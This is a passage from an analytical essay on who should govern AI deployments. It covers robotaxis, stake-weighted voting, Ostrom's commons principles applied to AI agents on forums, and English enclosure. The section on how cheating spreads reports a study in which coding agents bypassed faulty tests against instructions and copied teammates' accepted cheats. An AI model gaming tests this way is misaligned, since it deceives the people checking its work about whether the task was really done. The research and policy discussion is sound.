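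Nozick's examples apply less well to a public road, where nobody is in the position of the woman or the bus owner. A robotaxi company does not own the street. Nozick also excluded actions that violate other people's rights, and dangerous driving may be one of them. Saying that the company has a right to decide for itself would assume what needs to be proved.

Defenders of the all-affected principle answer the suitors example in several ways. Arrhenius points out that having a say need not mean having a vote. The suitors may send poems and plead their case, and the woman may ignore them and keep a veto. Other writers restrict the principle to serious effects. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits it to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. The risk of being crippled by a car would probably qualify under this limit, but having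 a view spoiled by one would not.

A different restriction, the *all-subjected principle*, is based on coercion. It holds that people should have a say in decisions they must obey. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution to argue that women, who had the right to mount the scaffold, should also have the right to enter the legislature. The principle would give a pedestrian a say if her city fined people for crossing in front of robotaxis, but it can exclude people who are put at risk by a decision they don't have to obey. Sweden put its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish law did not bind the Danes, and they had almost no democratic influence over the site, yet Arrhenius argues that they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

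Valentini (2024) argues in *Who Should Decide?* that neither principle works as a general rule. Applicants for a university post have the most at stake, but they should not help choose who gets it. A university could reasonably leave the choice to a whole department or to a small committee, depending on which serves teaching and research better. Valentini finds it more plausible that decision-makers should consider the interests of the people affected, though even this has exceptions. That seems right about votes, but officials can easily neglect a duty to consider the pedestrian's interests if she has no chance to tell them what those interests are. Anyone exposed to a serious risk should at least get a hearing, and any further influence should depend partly on how much she stands to lose.

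### Weighting influence by stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their *stakes*. A person's stake is the difference a decision makes to her interests, however strongly she feels about it. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with much at stake.

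In an invented example, a city considers closing a residential street to robotaxis. A thousand people live there, and each has 10 units at stake because of the danger and noise. Another 50,000 people ride through, and a detour would take each of them an extra minute, a loss of 0.1 units.

| | Residents | Through travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Stake per person | 10 | 0.1 |
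| Total stake | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of influence, counted by heads | 2% | 98% |
| Share of influence, weighted by stake | 67% | 33% |

Counted by heads, travellers outnumber residents 50 to 1. Weighted by stake, residents outweigh travellers 2 to 1.

The city would still need a vote, because stakes measure how much people stand to gain or lose, not which option is better for them. Some residents may want robotaxis at their door. If 700 residents favour the closure, and the other 300 and all the travellers oppose it, the closure fails by 8,000 to 7,000. With all the travellers opposed, it needs more than 750 residents in favour to pass.

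Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a vote weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose can pick the best option for the group. In the simplest version, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how well off person *i* would be under option *x*, and her vote between *x* and *y* has the weight |*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)|. If everyone votes for whichever option is better for her, *x* wins exactly when its supporters stand to gain more in total than its opponents stand to lose, so the winner is the option with the higher total of *u*. They also allow for priority to the worse off by counting a gain as larger when it goes to someone who has less.

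The proof brings back the problem of adding up small benefits. With 150,000 travellers instead of 50,000, their total stake would be 15,000, and their lost minutes would outweigh the residents' safety. Scanlon's contractualism would not allow this, because no single traveller has a complaint nearly as strong as a resident's. A city that used stake-weighted votes would therefore still need to limit the risk that a majority could impose.

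#### Who sets the stakes

Small errors in measurement can reverse the result. If a traveller's true stake is 0.3 units rather than 0.1, the travellers win by 15,000 to 10,000. Residents who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a robotaxi company has a reason to exaggerate the delay.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice that covers how well people's lives go, not just their money. They admit they have no ready-made method for this. Arrhenius argues that evidence and reasoning should settle who is affected. A vote on the question would require an earlier vote on who could take part, and so on without end. He is right that voting cannot make an estimate of who is affected true. But some official must still produce the estimate, and residents may have good reason to distrust it.

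Another worry is that weighting votes by what people have at stake would favor the rich, since people who own more may have more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighted votes against this objection in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. They answer that a large sum of money is not always a large interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

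Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. This would discourage exaggeration, because a resident who used all her voting power on robotaxis would have none left when the council proposed to close her child's school. It would also be hard on her if both issues came up in the same year. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal because they think a person's weight in one decision should not depend on her weight in others.

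Precise weights are unworkable, but crude ones are already common. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that every election gives a weight of one to insiders and zero to everyone else. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only people living in the city could vote, although many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too. A city could instead use a few broad classes, which would be less exact than precise weights but harder to manipulate. For example, it might reserve two-thirds of the places on a street panel for residents and the rest for regular travellers, publish its reasons, and let anyone challenge them.

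### The case for local decisions

If most of a risk falls on one neighbourhood, giving more say to those with more at stake favours letting that neighbourhood decide. The European Union has a related principle, *subsidiarity*, popularly understood as taking decisions as close to the citizen as possible. Residents also know things that a company's maps may leave out, such as which corner children use when the school's main gate is locked.

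Local control also allows experiments. One town could limit robotaxis to 15 miles per hour near schools while its neighbour allowed 25. The towns would learn fairly quickly how the limits affected delays and complaints, but very slowly how they affected injuries. At the rate Waymo reports, a town whose robotaxis drove five million miles a year would expect one injury crash with a pedestrian about every eight years. Many towns would have to pool their results before anyone could tell which speed limit was safer.

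### The case against

Local decisions often affect people outside the area. If one town closes its main street to robotaxis, the cars may use the next town's streets, where residents had no vote on the closure. Small towns also lack engineers who can assess driving software. The fuller version of subsidiarity accounts for both limits by assigning a problem to the body best able to handle it.

A patchwork of rules is another risk. Fung and Gray cite Dahl's figure of 1,467 political bodies in the New York metropolitan region in 1970. Even if only a few dozen of them could regulate robotaxis, one ride might fall under several sets of rules. A car can easily store different speed limits, but it is much harder to build one that complies if one town requires a flashing roof light and the next forbids it.

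Local power can also lead to hold-ups. Suppose a route would earn $1 million a year but needs permission from five towns. If each town demands $300,000 a year, the total is $1.5 million and the route never opens, although all five could have shared the gain.

Incumbents may capture a council, and taxi firms can easily fill a public meeting. A taxi driver who would lose his income has a serious stake and deserves a hearing. But he is in much the same position as Toscanini's musicians, since he has no right to keep customers who prefer to ride with someone else. People who have influence are often reluctant to share it. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 then tended to defend institutions they had previously attacked. But capture also happens at higher levels of government, where a robotaxi company may find it cheaper to win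 over one state agency than fifty councils.

Councils may also overlook people who would benefit but have not organised. In the street example, 200 disabled people might rely on robotaxis to reach a clinic there because they cannot walk from the next street. If each has 30 units at stake, they add 6,000 units to the travellers' 5,000, and the closure fails even if every resident wants it. They may live all over the city, never have met, and find it hard to attend an evening meeting. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) lists better mobility for people who cannot drive among the technology's possible benefits. Disabled people are also among the pedestrians a badly driven car endangers most, so a council should ask them what they want before anyone claims to speak for them.

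Moving the decision upwards would not necessarily help, because national officials could overlook the same 200 people. It makes more sense to divide the issues between levels. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we must settle three things together: where and to whom decisions apply, who takes part in them, and which issues they cover. A national or state body could test vehicles and collect crash reports, while a town chose pick-up points and speeds near schools. A regional body could stop a town from blocking a through route just to extract a payment, provided it heard the town's residents first. Similarly, a forum's moderators could decide whether agents may post, and the hosting company could deal with agents that attack its servers.

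### From notice to veto

Forms of participation differ in how much power they give. In the table they run from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What affected people can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn about a plan before it takes effect | They cannot change it |
| Comment | Send objections and evidence | Officials can file them and carry on |
| Deliberative panel | Hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations | Officials choose the question and may ignore the answer |
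| Seat on a board | Vote through a representative | Other members can outvote her |
| Veto | Stop the plan | A few people can block something that many need |

Notice alone does not give people a say, but they need it to use any form of voice. A seat on a board can carry less influence than it appears to. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a board where one member has one vote and three others have two each. A majority requires four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger members can reach four by themselves, so the smallest member's vote can never change the result. If that member represented the residents, they might get more from a well-publicised panel.

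The UK Government paper recommends that companies consult local communities before a trial, and that the results inform conditions such as times, places and maximum speeds. It also proposes a committee of experts and lay members to advise regulators on ethics and safety. Both measures go beyond notifying residents, but neither would let them refuse a trial.

#### A British deliberation on self-driving buses

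Cohen, Jones and Cavoli (2017), in *Social and behavioural questions associated with automated vehicles*, advised the British government to hold a deliberative exercise with citizens. Their workshops had included people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, put similar questions to the public. They surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops on how a self-driving city bus should behave, asking participants to weigh eight values.

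Safety, legality and trust came out on top, and cost came last. Reed and colleagues also identified five "ethical red lines" with broad support:

- Self-driving vehicles should make roads safer.
- Clear laws should govern how they operate.
- They should never put anyone in danger for the sake of speed or savings.
- They should protect all road users equally.
- Companies may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, but only openly and within privacy law.

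The demand for equal protection would count against the first hypothetical robotaxi fleet, which saved passengers but killed more pedestrians. The two groups disagreed, however, about whether a bus should always obey the rules of the road. Workshop participants strongly favoured this, whereas survey respondents wanted the bus to break a rule if obeying it would cause an injury. Reed and colleagues think some differences may be due to people understanding the scenarios differently.

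The project dates from July 2023, when very few self-driving services existed anywhere, so most participants were probably judging a description rather than a bus they had encountered. It focused on how the bus should behave, a narrower question than whether a town should have one. The organisers, who included a technology developer, hoped that public engagement would help new vehicles to be welcomed and "not scuppered by a minority of vocal opponents". A transport charity paid for the work, and no authority had to act on the results.

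Residents would gain much more from the same exercise if a council ran it before issuing a permit, let the panel recommend refusal, and had to publish its reasons if it rejected the panel's advice.

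## Ostrom's design principles applied to AI agents

Having a say in making rules matters little if people do not follow the rules. Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles are features shared by the groups that kept their own rules longest. But those groups were made up of neighbours, and AI agents differ from neighbours in ways that weaken several of the principles.

### What Ostrom compared

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared shared resources that their users had long managed well with others where self-management had failed or looked fragile. The successes included Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese mountain forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The failures included Turkish coastal fisheries where fishers had failed to limit the number of boats. Her colleagues at Indiana University had also built a database of case studies recording who used each resource,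 what rules they followed, how much they took and what condition the resource was in.

Ostrom looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and found none. Some groups drew lots, some took fixed turns, and some closed the resource for part of the year. The groups that lasted had more general features in common, as three Japanese villages show.

Ostrom's account of the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka draws on research by the political scientist Margaret McKean. The villagers cut timber, thatch and animal fodder on common mountain land. The right to cut belonged to the household, and a household could not split without the village's permission, so a family gained no extra share by growing. The headman announced the days when cutting could begin, and detectives patrolled the land to catch anyone who started early.

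A detective might settle a small offence quietly in return for some sake. For a worse one, he could hold the offender's tools, horse and harvest until the offender paid a fine. As a last resort, the village could shun or banish someone who would not stop. One former detective told McKean about finding some thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before opening day. They said their vegetables would die without the poles and that the headman had set the date too late. The village settled for a donation to its school. With a fixed schedule of fines, it could not have taken into account that the headman's date was partly to blame.

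### The eight principles and a later test

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás tested the principles from Ostrom's 1990 book against 91 later studies, from which they drew 77 separate cases. They split three of the principles in two to test each half separately. In the table, a case fits a principle if the group met the principle and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed.

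| Principle | What it requires | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | (a) It is clear who has the right to take from the resource | 53 | 10 |
| | (b) The limits of the resource itself are clear | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Congruence | (a) Rules on when, where, how and how much people may take suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| | (b) What people get is proportional to the labour, materials or money they put in | 20 | 2 |
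| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the everyday rules can take part in changing them | 36 | 13 |
| 4. Monitoring | (a) Monitors actively check the resource and the people who use it | 50 | 13 |
| | (b) The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that reflect how serious the offence was and why it happened, from other users or from officials who answer to them | 25 | 11 |
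| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside government authorities do not challenge users' right to set up their own institutions | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Several connected levels share the work of use, upkeep, monitoring, enforcement, settling disputes and governing | 34 | 17 |

The eighth principle was meant for resources that are part of a larger system, such as a village canal fed by a regional river.

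Accountable monitors were most strongly linked to success. Of the 28 groups that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 that did not. Proportional costs and benefits were almost as strongly linked to success. The evidence was weakest for nested enterprises: 27 of the 40 groups with connected levels succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 without them. This was the only principle whose link to success fell short of the usual statistical standard, a less than 5% probability of so strong a link arising by chance.

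These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed. Cox and colleagues cite one Indian study in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Most cases also lacked information on several principles. Still, the empirical studies supported the principles fairly consistently, averaging about 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the nine purely theoretical papers.

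Cox and colleagues proposed revising three of Ostrom's eight principles. They would make the split in the first two permanent and specify that rules should suit local customs as well as the local environment. They would also separate monitoring people from monitoring the resource. For a forum, that would mean watching both the agents' posts and the moderators' backlog.

### From villagers to agents

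#### Members and copies

A forum can count only its accounts, and one person may be running fifty of them. Someone whose account the moderators ban can open another in a minute. A Japanese village could count its households, and a forum with reliable agent identifiers could do the same by treating each human member as a household.

The same rule should apply to voting. If every account had a vote, one user's fifty agents could outvote thirty people. Those fifty votes would not represent fifty independent opinions either. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge, Johnson (2026) points out that agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

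Roads have no membership, since anyone may walk down the street, but a city can still set geographic boundaries by deciding which streets robotaxis may use.

#### Rules that fit, and people who can change them

Cox and colleagues describe a forest in Nepal where the municipality of Dhulikhel banned people from taking anything. Villagers had always gathered fallen twigs for firewood and leaves for their animals' bedding. Few obeyed the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure. A hosting company that banned every agent from all its forums might make a similar mistake if some forums depended on an agent to translate for members or find duplicate questions.

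The second half of this principle is that people who add to the work should help do it. In the Andean irrigation system of Huaynacotas, each farmer helps maintain the canals in proportion to the land he irrigates. Users whose agents fill the moderators' queue usually don't help clear it.

Taking part in changing the rules means more than commenting on them. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, distinguish everyday rules from *constitutional* rules, which set how other rules change and who may change them. They argue that suggestion boxes and non-binding polls are not participation unless they have a formal role in changing the rules. By this standard, a forum whose host can ignore its members' vote on agents does not satisfy the third principle.

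Agents can also act faster than a community can meet. A village assembly could meet a few times a year because grass grows slowly, but an agent can post a thousand answers the night before a meeting. Members could decide in advance that the software will hold all agents' posts whenever the queue exceeds a set length, and then meet to discuss what to do. *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, reports that experimental subjects who could communicate took less from a shared resource, even though nothing bound them to their promises. But those subjects talked directly with the others who were taking from the resource, while someone who sends an agent to a forum may never read the discussion.

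#### Who watches

Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it matters whom the monitors work for. In Jylachitti, each household helped pay two guards, and the villagers supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not help supervise them, and people were taking too much from the forest by the end of the study. Moderators drawn from a forum's membership resemble the guards in Jylachitti. Having a robotaxi company report on its own cars is further from the ideal than the arrangement in either forest, because the monitor works for the party it is supposed to monitor.

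Monitoring can also take little effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water. Labels on agents' posts would similarly make cheating on a forum easier to spot. Rival buyers can't see a shopping agent's purchases, so the marketplace must monitor them.

#### Penalties without shame or memory

The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that the real reason Ostrom's groups succeeded was that each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". A villager who lost her neighbours' trust, for example, had to go on living next to them. An agent is not vulnerable to a forum's members, and its user may be only slightly so.

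Many agents also keep no memory between tasks, so an agent that moderators punish may have no record of it in its next task. Johnson therefore treats sanctions mainly as containment. Warnings may deter an attentive user, but posting limits and suspensions reduce the damage even if nobody learns from them. At the higher levels, the system alerts the operator, who can repair or stop the agent. Johnson would also quarantine an agent that seems to be malfunctioning before punishing it. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour one side suggest an attack. This scheme is a sensible adaptation of Ostrom's fifth principle, but Johnson's simulation did not test the sanctions.

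*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers some direct evidence on punishment. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but produced 1.6 for the group. Human players contribute more when they can pay to punish one another, but the language models contributed slightly less when they had that option. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for today's agents.

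#### Disputes and higher levels

Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that local courts settled more than a century ago. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities had no effective way to settle their conflict with newcomers, and in 1999 four people were shot. A forum needs something much simpler than a court to settle disputes, such as a thread where a user can contest her agent's suspension and get an answer within a few days. But agents can write appeals too, and a thousand appeals would block the thread for everyone. Johnson proposes limiting how many disputes each agent can start in a given period.

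For a forum, the outside authority that can override local rules is usually the hosting company rather than a government. A ban on agents gives moderators little security if the company can sell an agent's operator the right to post anyway. Connected levels of governance also matter, because an operator can spread its misconduct across many forums. If an agent posts two dangerous answers on each of a hundred forums, each forum's moderators see at most two, and only a record shared by all the forums would show the full two hundred.

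### A forum with twenty hours a week

Suppose the wiring forum's volunteers have 20 hours a week to check posts, and each post takes 6 minutes. They can check 200 posts a week. Human members write 150 and each agent writes 10, so five agents use up the remaining capacity. A sixth agent brings the total to 210, which is more than the volunteers can check, even though its user did nothing different from the first five.

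With 20 agents, the forum receives 350 posts a week. Checking them all would take 35 hours, so 150 posts go unchecked.

A cap of 50 agent posts a week would immediately solve the problem of volume, but it would block good answers along with bad ones. If the slots were first come, first served, the fastest agents might fill them all by Monday morning. Dividing the slots equally among the agents would let a user double her share by running a second agent.

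A *deposit* acts on the quality of posts. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the user whose agent sends it, and she loses a $5 deposit if the moderators judge it bad. Ten of the agents are careful, with 5% bad posts, and ten are careless, with 30%. If moderators checked everything, a careless agent would lose an average of $1.50 per post, more than the post is worth, so its user would withdraw the agent. But if there are 350 posts and the moderators have time to check only 200, a bad post has a 57% chance of being caught. The average loss falls to 86 cents, so the careless agents stay. The deposit would have to rise to about $6 to drive them out. Even then, the ten careful agents would bring the total to 250 posts, still more than the moderators could check. A $6 deposit might also be trivial for a company but too much for a student.

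The third measure is to require a *named sponsor* for each agent, a member whose identity the forum has checked and who is responsible for what the agent does. If the 20 agents belong to five people with four each, the forum can allow each sponsor ten agent posts a week. The total is then 50, the most the moderators can handle, and a sponsor who adds a fifth agent gets no extra posts.

Sponsors could also contribute labour, as the farmers of Huaynacotas do. An agent's ten weekly posts take an hour to check, so if sponsors gave the forum an hour of checking a week for each agent they ran, they would cover the extra load however many agents arrived. They should check other people's agents rather than their own, and the forum would have to train them first.

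*Escalating suspension* is the closest to Ostrom's fifth principle. A forum could review each agent's record weekly and respond to bad posts with a warning, then a one-week suspension, then a four-week suspension, then a ban. An agent that broke the rules whenever it was allowed to post would be warned after week one and suspended for week three. It would post again in week four, be suspended for weeks five to eight, and be banned after posting in week nine. Over the nine weeks it would have posted 40 times, compared with 90 without the suspensions.

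But if the penalties apply to the account, the user can open a new one with a clean record after the second week and never miss a week. Penalties that apply to her as the sponsor prevent this, because she cannot replace herself as easily as she can replace an account. A cap on total posts works without sponsors, but individual allowances and suspensions do not, so the forum should require sponsors before it relies on them.

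Moderators could also use AI to check AI. If a reviewing agent screened all 200 agent posts and the moderators rechecked one in four, they would have 50 to read and would be back within their 20 hours. But the reviewing agent would itself need supervision. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a design workshop in which 15 participants imagined an AI steward for every commons. They asked who would design the stewards and who the stewards would answer to. Ostrom's fourth principle implies that the reviewing agent should answer to the forum's members, not to a company whose agents it reviews.

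### How cheating spreads among agents

Penalties also affect those who see them. A villager who watched her neighbour pay a fine learned that the village enforced its rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and suggests that agents who see a penalty may learn something else.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. A cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

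In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents without that sentence.

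Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels:

- When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.
- When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabelled cheat, 20% cheated. The same warning left 82% cheating if the record had already accepted the cheat.

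Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may take its acceptance as permission, and the cheat also shows them a method that works. The second explanation would account for agents that copied cheats they could see had been rejected. Penalising a cheat publicly can therefore also show other agents how to do it.

The experiments do not show that penalties fail to deter agents, because the agents saw what had happened to someone else and had nothing of their own at stake. The line about the audit mentioned both a reversal and a penalty, so its effect could have come from either. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

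The results suggest that a forum should check agents' posts before they appear, warn other agents early, and delete bad answers instead of leaving them up with a "rejected" label, although Vaid did not test whether deletion would help. Moderators might tell the sponsor privately exactly what was wrong and announce publicly only that they had imposed a penalty. That would preserve some of the openness of a village fine without showing others how to repeat the offence. A forum should also avoid telling agents that it will accept whatever passes its spam filter.

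### Whether the principles stretch this far

Ostrom derived her principles from fairly small groups that depended on a natural resource. Cox and colleagues thought several of the principles might also suit larger systems, but their review contained no evidence on this. In *A Proposal for Principled Decision-Making Beyond Design Principles*, Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023) argue that the principles "do not simply map over" to smart cities, which use networks of sensors and software to run public services. They work within Governing Knowledge Commons, a research programme on how communities govern shared information.

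One reason Sanfilippo and Frischmann give is that data differ from fish or timber. Two car parks might both direct drivers to free spaces, one using weight sensors and the other using cameras. Both systems deal equally well with the shortage of spaces, but the cameras also record who parked there, and someone could later use the recordings for policing or to charge richer drivers more. Rules designed to stop overuse would not address this. They also think it is too early to write new principles, because researchers are still gathering the evidence. They want cities to ask who gains what knowledge from a system, for what purposes, and who decides.

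These questions are a useful addition for robotaxis, which carry cameras down every street they use. They are less useful to a forum trying to protect its moderators, whose time is limited much like water in a canal. Ostrom's principles seem to apply best where agents use up something scarce, and least well where the harm comes from what an agent learns about people.

Recent work applies Ostrom's principles to AI in different ways. Garrido-Merchán uses them to classify institutions that share data, computing power or models, and interprets monitoring as the ability to audit where data came from and how a model behaves. This stays close to Ostrom because it still concerns a group of people running a shared resource. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats the principles as mechanisms that change the rewards inside organisations where people and AI agents work together. That is plausible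 within a firm, which can retrain an agent or switch it off, but a forum can't do either to a stranger's agent.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) scores each action an agent might take by adding up how well it complies with all eight of Ostrom's principles and subtracting the expected penalties. But the principles describe institutions, so some of them don't apply to a single action. Although a forum post can break a posting limit, for example, it can't comply with the principle that governance should have several connected levels.

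Other researchers let agents govern a resource of their own. In GovSim, a simulated fishery, language-model agents must limit their catch or the fish run out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups fail to preserve the stock. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version where five agents could propose rules, vote on them and have the software enforce them. With these powers, the share of groups in which every agent survived rose by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant. The powers gave no advantage when there were too few fish to support all five agents. The results are encouraging for agents that depend on the same resource, but an agent on a wiring forum does not depend on the forum.

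Agents on the open internet often lack any shared institution to which the principles could apply. Lee and colleagues argue that agents which meet there without common rules or a way to settle disputes do not form a society, however often they interact. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, looked for institutions in the OpenClaw ecosystem, where people run their own agents and a social network called Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents. Ruan chose a checklist based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons over Ostrom's framework, arguing that the framework concentrates on particular sets of rules and does not systematically cover everything a society needs. The ecosystem had at most 19% of the 64 functions on the list. The finding that little governance existed is credible, but the percentage depends on the list, and Ruan does not show that societies with more of the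 64 functions last longer, whereas Ostrom's principles have passed a test of that kind.

### Whether meeting all eight would be enough

The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* judges an institution successful if it makes a resource more sustainable and endures across generations because people comply with its rules. A group can meet both criteria and still treat outsiders unjustly. For example, five petrol stations could use pricing agents to keep prices high. The owners know who belongs, divide the profits by sales, decide the rules together and watch one another's prices. If one station undercuts the rest, the others respond with a small price cut the first time and a larger one the next. The owners settle disputes informally. If the authorities left them alone, the cartel could satisfy the principles and last for decades while drivers overpaid.

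Ostrom's groups also protected their resources partly by keeping people out. Cox and colleagues quote a study of fisheries that found villagers controlled fishing mainly by excluding outsiders. Those outsiders may have had good claims to the fishery, and its success does not show that excluding them was fair. With AI agents, established members might exclude a newcomer who needs an agent to take part, or a group of operators might write excellent rules for their agents without considering the people those agents meet.

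The third principle gives some protection, because it covers people affected by the rules, not only those who take from the resource. But it requires only that *most* of them can take part. In the hypothetical city where most residents rode in robotaxis, a process that included every rider and nobody else would meet this requirement but leave out the people for whom the first fleet made the streets more dangerous.

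Meeting all eight principles is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a deployment to be legitimate. The owner of a personal blog, for example, may decide without a vote to let labelled agents comment, and her readers have no grounds for complaint. In a space that many people depend on, meeting the principles is still good evidence that the rules suit the place, that someone will enforce them and that users can correct them. This evidence bears directly on whether a rule-maker keeps its promises, which Buchanan and Keohane count as part of legitimacy.

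The people who bear the consequences also need a place in the process. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, similarly argues that when agents share resources such as databases and code, humans should have a say in the values of the agents' institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences, even if agents could eventually run those institutions themselves. On the wiring forum, the person with the most at stake may be a reader about to open the fuse box who never joined the forum and found an agent's answer through a search engine.

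## Enclosure as a comparison

A village could satisfy most of Ostrom's principles and still lose its commons, because a higher authority could abolish the rights its rules protected. *Enclosure* is the conversion of a resource used under common rights into one controlled by a few owners. The British Parliament enclosed land in thousands of English parishes (local districts, usually one village each), mostly between 1750 and 1830. Critics of large technology companies say something similar is happening online, and people who object to AI agents on roads and in markets could say the same of those spaces.

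### What the commoners had

Common land usually had an owner. Rosenman's *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons* describes it as private land to which other people had a legal right of access. In a typical Midland parish, each farmer grew crops on strips scattered across two or three large open fields. The parish also had meadow, pasture and rough ground called waste around the fields.

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) lists the main rights over this land. Villagers could graze animals on the commons, and on the open fields after the harvest. They could cut bracken and gorse, cut turf for fuel, and dig stone, clay and sand for building. Poor families also *gleaned*, gathering the grain harvesters left behind, although a court ruled in 1788 that the common law gave them no general right to do so.

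Jeanette Neeson's thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, shows who held these rights in one county. Everyone who farmed open-field land, however small the farm, could use the common pasture, and so could the occupiers of some cottages. In forest and fen parishes, people with no land at all gathered firewood and gorse. The villages regulated grazing closely and seem to have enforced their rules well, so these were commons in Ostrom's sense, not the unregulated pasture Hardin imagined.

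Sharing land also had practical advantages for small farmers. Tan proposes in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* that open fields reduced the transaction costs of keeping a cow. A family that received a small private field in exchange for its shared grazing could therefore end up worse off, even if the two were valued equally.

### From petition to fence

At first, nobody could enclose a whole parish unless every landowner agreed. An act of Parliament got round this requirement. Heldring and colleagues describe the procedure:

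1. *Petition.* The landowners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting, and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They sent it to Parliament with a list of all the parish's landowners, the value of each holding, and whether its owner was for, against or neutral.
2. *Bill.* A committee of Members of Parliament (MPs), usually local ones, checked the bill against a long list of procedural requirements. If the committee approved, Parliament usually passed it.
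3. *Commissioners.* The act named a surveyor, who mapped the land, and usually three commissioners. They held meetings where people had to come forward and establish their rights.
4. *Award.* The commissioners divided up the land, posted their decision on the church door and had someone read it out in public. Objectors could appeal to the courts.
5. *Fencing.* The new owners hedged or fenced their land, the commissioners replaced old paths with new roads, and the common rights ended.

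In Kingston Deverill, Wiltshire, the enclosure commissioners first met in June 1782 and made their award in August 1785. Landowners shared the costs, which averaged at least £12 an acre, in proportion to their holdings. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, so some smallholders probably had to sell.

Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 enclosure acts. McCloskey, in *The enclosure of open fields* (1972), estimates that there were at least as many voluntary agreements. The area enclosed is less certain. *Enclosing the English Commons*, a University of Oxford case study, says that about 4,000 acts between 1760 and 1870 enclosed 7 million hectares, or a sixth of England. The unit should probably be acres, because 7 million hectares is more than half of England, while 7 million acres is about a fifth.

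### Counting acres instead of people

Parliament set no official level of consent until 1836. By convention, the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value had to agree, although some bills passed with less. The website Berkshire Enclosure says a simple majority by value was legally enough, and that promoters sought wider agreement mainly to avoid expensive disputes. The two accounts differ on the threshold, but in both, consent was measured by land value.

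Suppose a parish has 1,000 acres of equal value. Two large landowners have 400 acres each, and twenty smallholders have 10 acres each. Another sixty households own no land but gather fuel on the waste.

| How consent is counted | In favour, if only the two large owners agree |
|---|---|
| By value of land | 80% |
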